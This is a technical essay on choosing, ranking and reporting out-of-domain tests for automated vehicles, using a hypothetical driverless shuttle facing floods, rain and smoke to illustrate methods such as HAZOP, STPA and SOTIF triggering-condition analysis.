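The most direct evidence comes from Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), who studied 72 artificial disturbances of camera and lidar data in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They first measured each one's effect on recorded data, then fed those that ran fast enough into the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove itself along a public street at 20 km/h. They tested two driving systems, one that turned camera images directly into steering commands and one that used lidar to detect obstacles and plan a path.

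Errors on the recordings predicted failures on the street only moderately. The rank correlation between the two was 0.56 for the camera system and 0.40 for the lidar system, where 1 means that the rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. For the camera system, none of the five settings with the largest errors on recordings was among the five worst on the street. With one kind of lidar noise, the lidar system kept 94% of its detections on average, yet one run with the car failed after a tenth of the route. Brief gaps in detection may have been enough to disrupt the planner.

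Lambertenghi and colleagues also drove the camera system on a wet road, in sun glare, and with mud or raindrops on the windscreen. The system failed in 11 of 12 runs. They then trained a second version on artificially disturbed images, which completed all 12 runs. The artificial images must therefore have shared something useful with real mud and glare, though many looked nothing like them.

That is strong evidence that artificial disturbances help with training, but it is less clear how well they predict the effects of real ones. In the earlier tests, artificial glare made the original camera system fail at the three highest of five strengths, and real glare then made it fail every time. But the system completed its route with artificial raindrops at full strength, then failed all three runs with real raindrops, so the artificial test would have misled a tester who relied on it. The real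 runs used a longer stretch of the street, which may explain part of the difference.

More realistic simulation doesn't necessarily solve this. The software that added artificial rain and fog to the camera images was too slow to run in the moving car, and one detailed snow model for lidar took about 35 seconds per scan. The study also covers only one street and one car, with a camera model based on a 2016 design, so a modern robotaxi might behave differently.

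Staged physical tests have a similar problem. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could tune a system to recognise the standard dummies used on test tracks, and the system could still miss pedestrians dressed differently. Testers need evidence that their props resemble what the vehicle will meet, and they lack it for clean tap water on dark asphalt.

Schnitzer and colleagues propose comparing artificial images with real ones before relying on them for their driverless train. The track detector's average scores on the two kinds of image must agree within a set margin. They also compare activity inside the network, because similar scores could be a coincidence. The check is sensible, but it requires real images of the condition being tested, and there may be none for the rarest hazards.

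Out-of-domain results therefore have some predictive value, but a good result under artificial conditions is weak evidence of safety in real ones. A failure is usually more informative. If the shuttle's doors stay locked in clean, shallow water, the maker has a fault to fix, even if no real flood looks like the basin. The maker would learn much less about deep, dirty water from seeing the doors open. Failures can also mislead, for instance when the noise added to an image is of a kind that no working camera produces.

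### Reporting results without overclaiming

A good result outside the domain could tempt a maker to advertise the shuttle as "flood-tested". The easiest safeguard is to report results by region, with a separate pass criterion for each.

| Region (invented figures) | What counts as a pass | Runs | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | Completes the trip without endangering anyone | 900 | 891 | 99% |
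| At the exit | Stops before the water | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| In shallow water | Stops going deeper and releases the doors | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| All runs | | 1,000 | 969 | 96.9% |

The average of 96.9% is high, and readers could not tell from it that the shuttle usually fails once it is in the water. If a software update raised the passes inside the ODD to 898 and lowered those in the water to zero, the average would rise to 97.4%, even though the shuttle would now trap its passengers or drive deeper in every water test.

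The average also depends on how many runs the tester makes in each region. With the original software, halving the water tests to 10 runs with one pass would raise the average to 97.8% without any change to the shuttle. Weighting each region by how often it occurs on the street would fix this, and it is the right way to estimate the total number of failures. But floods are rare, so they would barely affect the weighted average, and trapping a passenger in rising water would still count the same as stopping sharply on a dry road.

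Schnitzer and colleagues avoid averages by giving every condition its own threshold. If sᵢ is the score under condition i and vᵢ the lowest acceptable score, the train's track detector has to satisfy

sᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every i.

Each condition has its own threshold, which depends on how likely and how severe the condition is, so a very good score in dim light can't make up for a bad one in fog. A further threshold applies to weaknesses that engineers find by looking for conditions missing from the original list.

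Separate scores help only if the regions aren't too broad. Zendel and colleagues reported scores for each hazard at three levels. As overexposure increased, their best program's score fell from 32.2 with none to 23.5 and then 17.0. For particles in the air, the score changed little, from 30.2 to 29.3. But that category combined fog and heavy rain with light snowfall, and the results within it varied so much that the researchers planned to split it.

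The report should also state the number of runs. If the shuttle had passed all 20 water tests, and the runs were independent, its true failure rate in that basin could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Its failure rate in other floods might be higher or lower.

Owotogbe and colleagues want an audit to state the scope and limits of its conclusion, and note that evidence can go out of date when the software or its surroundings change. A careful entry for the shuttle might therefore read: "The shuttle, using software version 4.2 and with no one on board, made 20 runs in 30 centimetres of still, clean water. In 2 of them, it stopped going deeper and released its doors. Standing water is outside the ODD, and this result does not permit operation in it."

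## How a test designer chooses out-of-domain conditions

A careful report on the shallow basin doesn't explain why the maker tested water rather than smoke, a sinkhole or a herd of cattle. A tester can choose among such conditions in four steps: list the candidates, sort them by kind, rank them by expected harm, and write a plan for those worth testing. This procedure is a suggestion, not a standard, but engineers already use most of the methods in it.

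The quickest way to start the list is to reverse every line of the ODD. For the shuttle, this gives standing water, rain above the limit, smoke dense enough to breach the visibility limit, and snow. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) examines software that plans a car's path on German motorways. Its ODD has no pedestrians, and all vehicles in it drive forwards. Reversing those lines gives a person walking away from a broken-down car and a driver backing up to a missed exit. The designer can also reverse the paper's written assumptions that the map is always accurate and that the car has no trailer or roof rack.

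This finds only what somebody thought to exclude or assume. Fireworks would not be on the shuttle's list, because its ODD doesn't mention them.

### Guide words

Guide-word analysis prompts people to think of conditions they haven't written down. Its best-known form, HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), began in chemical plants in the early 1970s. A team splits a system into parts, lists the parameters of each part, and combines every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For a valve, combining "more" with "flow" leads the team to ask what happens if too much comes through. In *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues note that the standard guide words don't cover an automated vehicle's tasks, so engineers have to adapt the method.

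Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted HAZOP for computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They follow the light from its source, through the air, off the objects in the scene and into the camera, and then follow the data through the program. Anything that loses information on the way counts as a hazard. Their model has seven parts with 52 parameters. They added guide words for space and time, such as "close" and "early", to make 17 in total, which gives 884 combinations of a parameter and a guide word. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine experts spent a year on these combinations. One combination can have several meanings, and the final checklist has 947 entries.

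One entry combines the part "objects", the parameter "reflectance" and the guide word "close":

- **Meaning:** A reflecting object is closer to the camera than expected.
- **Consequence:** The reflections are larger than expected.
- **Hazard:** The program takes the mirrored scene for a real one.

For the shuttle, the reflecting object could be still water just past the bend. At dusk the water might mirror the lit front of the hospital, and the camera component might misinterpret the reflection as a street continuing downwards. The tester can add "still water at dusk with lit buildings behind it" to the list, a case that someone who had imagined only brown, leafy water would have missed.

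The checklist can also expose gaps in existing tests. Six experts applied it to stereo vision, which measures distance by comparing the images from two cameras. They judged 289 entries relevant, then looked for those hazards in three popular test datasets. The dataset with the most contained 76, or about a quarter. Many effects of the air, the sensor, and several light sources acting together were missing from all three.

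In the areas where the experts marked hazards, six algorithms had error rates between 1.05 and 2.23 times those for the whole images, although one dataset lacked much of the reference data needed to measure errors. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) later confirmed with nine algorithms that images containing hazards tend to be the difficult ones.

CV-HAZOP covers computer vision, so it does not address whether a shuttle would float in a flood. A deeper limitation of HAZOP in general, which *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) mentions in passing, is that it assumes a problem can arise only when something deviates from the intended design. A shuttle designed to stop wherever it detects water could stop in the middle of a flood without deviating from that design. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) adds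 that success depends greatly on the analysts, and that results become questionable when the boundary of the study is vague. A vague boundary is a particular worry for a study of everything outside an ODD.

The lists also grow quickly. Bagschik and colleagues studied a driverless vehicle with a very limited task, protecting roadworks on the hard shoulder. They identified 37 malfunctions and 108 scenes, and generated more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios. Automatic filtering still left 750 for people to assess. In *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development*, Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues (2020) found that all 37 malfunctions look like one of six behaviours from outside the vehicle, such as failing to brake or turning when it should not. Grouping scenarios by these behaviours removes much of the duplication, but engineers must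 later trace each behaviour back to its possible causes.

### Unsafe actions by people and software

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from a command instead of a parameter. Analysts ask when giving or not giving the command would be unsafe, and then what could lead the person or program in charge to treat that as safe.

*A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions* turns this into tests for a prototype with a safety driver on board. In one example, the driver fails to brake on entering a slower stretch of road while the automated system is switched off. A possible cause is that a display light wrongly shows the system as on, and the driver believes it. To recreate this, engineers alter the display software so that the light comes on, and the car approaches a 30 mph sign at 50 mph. The test succeeds if the driver does not believe that the system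 is active. Testers can't observe a belief, so they would have to ask the driver or infer it from the braking.

The project produced 635 such scenarios, 276 of them about the brake pedal. These counts don't show how many faults the tests exposed.

For the shuttle, one relevant command is to leave the depot. The control room might send it out because the rain has eased and the weather service has lifted its warning, although the water at the bend is still rising. Applying guide words to a camera would not have found this case. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (Innes and Lin, 2023) combines STPA with simulation to look specifically for accidents caused by wrong assumptions about a system's surroundings. Its case study, a car's door locks, is close to the basin problem, but the work is a proof of concept.

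STPA depends on the analysts' diagram of who controls what. If the diagram omits the city's drainage department, the analysts will probably miss the case where a drain is blocked and nobody reports it.

### Triggering conditions under ISO 21448

The standard ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which deals with vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken. A triggering condition is a specific circumstance that activates a weakness in a system's specification or performance. Conrad and Schildbach give the example of a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. The weakness does no harm on a straight road, but when a slower car is ahead on a curve, the radar detects it late, the system brakes late, and the two vehicles collide.

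A tester can work through this chain starting from the weakness. If the shuttle's camera component has learned to recognize water as dark and shiny, the tester looks for water that is neither, such as the brown flood.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers on such searches and pointed out that the chain can stop partway. A flash of glare may hide the car ahead in one image, but the tracking software will very likely fill the gap. Even a hazard may harm nobody unless the situation is already demanding, for instance because the car ahead is close. A test therefore needs both the triggering condition and a demanding situation. A test that puts brown water at the end of a long straight road, with the shuttle moving at walking pace, might reveal nothing.

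In the usual search, as *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes it, engineers define the ODD first and then look for triggering conditions that could affect the system. Someone who follows this literally will find mostly conditions inside the domain, but a tester can apply the same method outside it. The method also combines well with STPA, which *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba and colleagues, 2023) used to search for triggering conditions.

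### Changed scenes and past incidents

Counterfactual analysis changes one thing in a real situation to find out what the system would have done. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) edited photographs of real streets to insert 21 kinds of hazard, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle. Everything else in the scene was meant to stay the same, so a change in the planned path should be a reaction to the hazard. The benchmark has 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes.

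Seven driving planners received the pairs. Their planned paths ran into the hazard region in 78% to 92% of the edited scenes. On average, the hazard shifted a planner's path by only 1.25 to 2.20 metres, and the planner whose path shifted least ran into the hazards most often.

This isn't a crash rate, because the planners produced one path for one moment, and a real car would have had further chances to brake. A few edits may also look odd, although people checked 168 by hand and found 163 acceptable. Still, the results suggest that good scores on ordinary streets are weak evidence of how a planner will handle unusual hazards. The method misses any hazard outside the 21 kinds that its designers thought to insert.

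*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes another form of counterfactual analysis, which replays crashes in a simulator with an automated vehicle in one of the roles and grades each run by how close in time the vehicles came to colliding. The other vehicle follows a fixed path, so it can't swerve or brake as a real driver might.

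Incident records describe conditions that are known to occur. Any sensible list today would include Waymo's flooded road and closed lanes. But the records cover only problems that have already happened and been reported. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) also note in *Ozone* that crash reports give separate facts rather than continuous movement, so researchers must reconstruct the movement before they can stage a test. Reporting rules also differ between jurisdictions, so crash counts from one are a poor guide to frequencies in another. For a single route, the local bus company may be a better source than any national database.

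### Camera faults

An out-of-domain condition is harder to handle with a damaged sensor. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a systematic way to list what can go wrong with a camera. It sorts the causes into five types: manufacturing variation, ageing, use, the environment, and interaction with the rest of the vehicle. Each cause has a few possible states. A lens scratch, for example, can be absent, low or high.

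Situation coverage means listing every feasible combination of these states and checking which ones the tests or requirements include. The six causes under "use" have 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 144 combinations. Some causes occur together, so some combinations are contradictory, and removing those leaves 108. The other four grids have 72, 36, 12 and 24 entries, so the five grids have 252 entries in all.

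That number is manageable only because the grids are separate. Combining all five would give more than 80 million situations. But separate grids leave out combinations such as a scratched lens in poor light, because the scratch belongs to "use" and the light to "environment". The underlying list of causes also omits irregular effects such as ghost images from reflecting surfaces, which a flooded street could well produce. CV-HAZOP includes reflections, so the two lists complement each other. Shahbeigi and colleagues present their framework without test results, and it is unknown how many faults it would find.

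### Automated scenario generation

A computer can keep generating scenarios long after a person would tire of writing them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) used two language models on a laptop to create obstacle layouts for a simulated robot. One model generated layouts and the other critiqued them. After each simulation, a program selected either a variation on a layout that had caused trouble or a new kind of layout to generate next.

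Over 50 runs per layout, 512 of these generated layouts led to more failures and more collisions than two sets of 512 random ones. In one generated layout, a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point caused 144 collisions in 50 runs. The tests also showed that the robot could not detect when it was boxed in, so it either kept trying until time ran out or pushed an obstacle aside.

However, the generated layouts were less varied in some respects. Their obstacles lay mainly along eight directions, and there were usually as many as the rules allowed. Random placement covered the room more evenly and produced one very bad layout by chance. Hodge and colleagues sensibly recommend using both methods.

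Their robot stayed at the edge of its domain because the instructions included the ODD as a set of rules. When they experimented with removing the room description, the model began to make obstacles larger than the permitted maximum. They considered this an error, but it suggests that a tester could use such a tool for out-of-domain tests by deliberately relaxing one rule at a time, for example permitting water in the street, while keeping the others.

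### Sorting the candidates

Candidates from these methods will overlap, and they need different kinds of test. Six kinds cover most of them.

| Kind of condition | Shuttle example | What it means for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Just past a threshold | Rain of 10 mm an hour, when the limit is 7.6 | Test a series of levels that starts inside the limit |
| A missing or new kind of object | A manhole without its cover, or fireworks in the street | Vary how the object looks as well as where it is |
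| A combination of individually permitted conditions | Low sun, wet cobbles and a steep street | Usually move it to the in-domain tests |
| A fault in the system | Mud on a camera lens | Test it alone, then with an out-of-domain condition |
| Misuse | The control room ignores a storm warning | Include the staff and their instructions in the test |
| Too remote to matter | A tidal wave in a city far from the sea | Leave it out and record why |

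A test designer can easily mistake a combination of permitted conditions for an out-of-domain condition. An ODD that permits low sun, wet cobbles and steep streets also permits all three at once, unless it has a rule that restricts the combination. A test that combines them should therefore apply the stricter criterion for permitted conditions.

Zhang and colleagues observe that nobody has a method for defining an ODD completely, so it can be unclear whether a condition exposes a weakness inside the domain or falls outside it. In doubtful cases, a tester can treat the condition as permitted. A maker who disagrees can amend the ODD to exclude the condition, which is useful in itself.

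The designer should rule out only a few conditions as "too remote." Snow in a warm city is rare but not absurd, so the designer keeps it for the ranking.

### Ranking by expected harm

For each remaining condition, the tester estimates four numbers:

- e is how many times a shuttle meets the condition per million kilometres.
- u is the chance that the resulting ODD exit goes unnoticed.
- h1 is the chance of serious harm if the exit goes unnoticed.
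- h2 is the chance of serious harm if the shuttle notices.

The expected number of encounters with serious harm, per million kilometres, is then

R = e × [u × h1 + (1 − u) × h2].

Both h1 and h2 should include harm to people outside the shuttle.

With invented values for the shuttle, the ranking looks like this:

| Condition | e | u | h1 | h2 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing water | 5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0925 |
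| Heavy rain | 400 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0472 |
| Dense smoke | 2 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00019 |

For standing water, for example, R = 5 × [0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.005] = 5 × 0.0185 = 0.0925. Standing water ranks first even though the shuttle meets it 80 times less often than heavy rain. A tester who chose conditions by frequency alone would have put nearly all the effort into rain.

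The two halves of the formula also show what to test. About 81% of the risk from water comes from exits that the shuttle doesn't notice, so the tests should concentrate on detection and on what happens once the shuttle is in the water. For heavy rain, 83% of the risk comes from exits that the shuttle does notice, so a better rain detector would barely help, and the maker should test how and where the shuttle stops. With smoke, even a perfect detector would reduce R only from 0.03 to 0.02.

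These results depend on estimates that may be badly wrong. Suppose nobody has tested the shuttle's water detector, and the engineers think u could be anything from 0.05 to 0.8. R for water then runs from about 0.036 to 0.205. At the low end, water ranks below heavy rain, and at the high end, its risk is more than four times that of heavy rain. The two risks are equal when u is just under 0.1.

Uncertainty is therefore reason enough to test, provided that the result could change a decision. If the shuttle noticed the water in all of thirty staged approaches, the designer could conclude with 95% confidence that u is at most about 9.5% for floods like those in the test. R for water would then be at most 0.046, if the other three values are right, and heavy rain would become the first priority. A similar test for snow would be wasted, because R would be only 0.001 even if the shuttle never noticed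 snow.

The formula counts one broken leg and a shuttle full of drowned passengers equally if both qualify as serious harm. It also treats encounters as separate, although one storm may flood several streets and catch a dozen shuttles with the same software. A maker who worries about such events could calculate a second ranking for harm to many people at once, which would probably place water and smoke higher.

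### Writing the test plan

The plan should divide each condition into severity levels, because a single row called "standing water" can cover anything from a puddle to a river. The levels should include mild ones, since light fog was much harder for the runway monitors to detect than heavy fog. Each level then needs a pass criterion that suits the condition.

| Condition | Severity levels | What counts as a pass |
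|---|---|---|
| Standing water ahead | 5, 15 and 30 cm deep, clear and brown | Stops at least 5 m short |
| Standing water around the shuttle | 15 and 30 cm deep | Drives no deeper and releases the doors |
| Heavy rain | 8, 15, 30 and 50 mm an hour | Recognises the exit and stops out of the traffic |
| Dense smoke | Visibility of 80, 40 and 10 m | Slows at the first sign and stops without hitting anything |

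When several manoeuvres would be safe, a test should accept any of them. Luo and colleagues define a set of acceptable responses for each hazard, so a planner may slow down, stop, give way or go around it, depending on the space available. They then score the distance the vehicle keeps from the hazard. If d is the closest distance between the vehicle's path and the hazard, and s is the required distance, the score for a scene is 0 when the path enters the hazard and otherwise the smaller of d/s and 1. A shuttle that should stay 5 metres from the water but stops 4 metres away would score 0.8. The score is useful for comparing software versions, but the test plan also needs a pass-or-fail result, and this shuttle fails because it came closer than 5 metres.

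The plan should fix the number of runs before testing starts. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a study in which researchers planned in advance about 50 valid runs for each of 200 kinds of injected perception error, and about 9,000 runs without any error. A run ended when the vehicle had crossed safely, caused a collision or halted indefinitely. If the simulator crashed, they discarded the run and repeated it. Fifty runs without a collision would put an upper bound of about 6% on the collision rate. A shuttle tester should also save the random seed for each run, because the researchers didn't, and nobody can replay a particular failure from their study exactly.

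If the plan doesn't fix the number of trials, a tester can keep going until the results look good. A shuttle that misses one flood in ten has a 4% chance of detecting thirty in a row. But if the tester starts again after each miss and reports only the final series, the shuttle will eventually pass. The plan can let the tester stop early after a serious failure, since the maker then has a fault to fix. The count should restart from zero for the new software, and the report should list the abandoned series.

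The tester also has to decide whether to do thirty runs in total or thirty of each version. The first row of the plan has three depths and two colours of water, which makes six versions. Thirty runs in total would mean five of each, and five successes in five runs are compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%. Thirty of each would take 180 runs. A reasonable compromise would be to do thirty runs of the version that seems hardest and fewer of the rest.

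Finally, every excluded condition needs a written reason. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that when a design choice cannot be settled numerically, a suitable requirement is that the developers have justified it and a set number of independent experts have reviewed and approved the reasons. The same requirement works for exclusions. The entry for snow might read: "Snow was not tested because we expect one encounter in ten million kilometres, and R stays below that of the tested conditions even if the shuttle never detects snow. This decision should be reviewed if the service moves to another city." A later reader who disagrees can then see which estimate to challenge.

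### Blind spots and a reserve of tests

The list of possible out-of-domain conditions never ends, and Poddey and colleagues gave good reasons why. A tester can still use an incomplete list if it is ranked, because the tester needs to know only which condition to test next.

A test designer can roughly estimate how many conditions are missing from the list by having two teams compile lists separately. Suppose one team finds 40 conditions, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's conditions. If it also found half of all the conditions that exist, the total is about 60. Together the teams have listed 50, so perhaps ten are missing. This estimate assumes that the teams think independently. If they tend to think of the same conditions, the true number missing is higher. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

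Another fair objection is that the estimates are guesses. The order of some conditions is fragile. If the shuttle met standing water half as often as estimated, water would drop just below heavy rain. Other positions are much firmer. Snow would have to be about 160 times more common to rank as high as smoke. A maker can publish the ranges, see which positions could change, and test those conditions first. A maker who refuses to estimate is still guessing. For example, leaving out a flood test assumes that floods don't matter, and others can't check that assumption if it isn't written down.

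The objection about shared blind spots is harder to answer. Graubohm and colleagues acknowledge that experts who examine scenarios by hand may misjudge or omit relevant hazards. Experts who trained together and worked on the same vehicle tend to overlook the same things, so adding more of them won't necessarily help. Hodge and colleagues observed a similar problem, which they call confirmation bias, when a single language model both wrote and criticised the scenarios. Partly for that reason, they used a different model as the critic.

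A maker can reserve some of its tests for conditions that its own experts did not choose. Out of 100 different tests, it might reserve 20. The share is a matter of judgement, but it should be large enough that the tests occasionally reveal failures the experts did not expect.

The tester could fill some of the reserve at random by taking a standard list of road and weather attributes, drawing values outside the ODD, and discarding only the impossible combinations. If the shuttle mishandles 5% of such combinations, 20 random draws have a 64% chance of including at least one that it mishandles. If it mishandles 1%, the chance is 18%. Random draws are therefore better at finding broad weaknesses than narrow ones, and they can't find weaknesses that depend on attributes missing from the list.

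Outsiders should choose the rest of the conditions. Bus drivers know which bends flood, and firefighters know how smoke moves along a street. A wheelchair user may ask how to leave a shuttle that has stopped with its ramp over a ditch. The tester should ask these people for conditions before showing them the ranked list, or they will tend to comment on the list instead of adding to it. The developers shouldn't learn which conditions were chosen until they have finished the software, so that they can't tune it to pass.

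The tester should record the results of the reserve tests separately. If the shuttle fails much more often on these than on the experts' tests under comparable pass criteria, the experts have probably listed conditions they had already prepared it for. The maker should then give the outsiders a larger share of the next round's tests.
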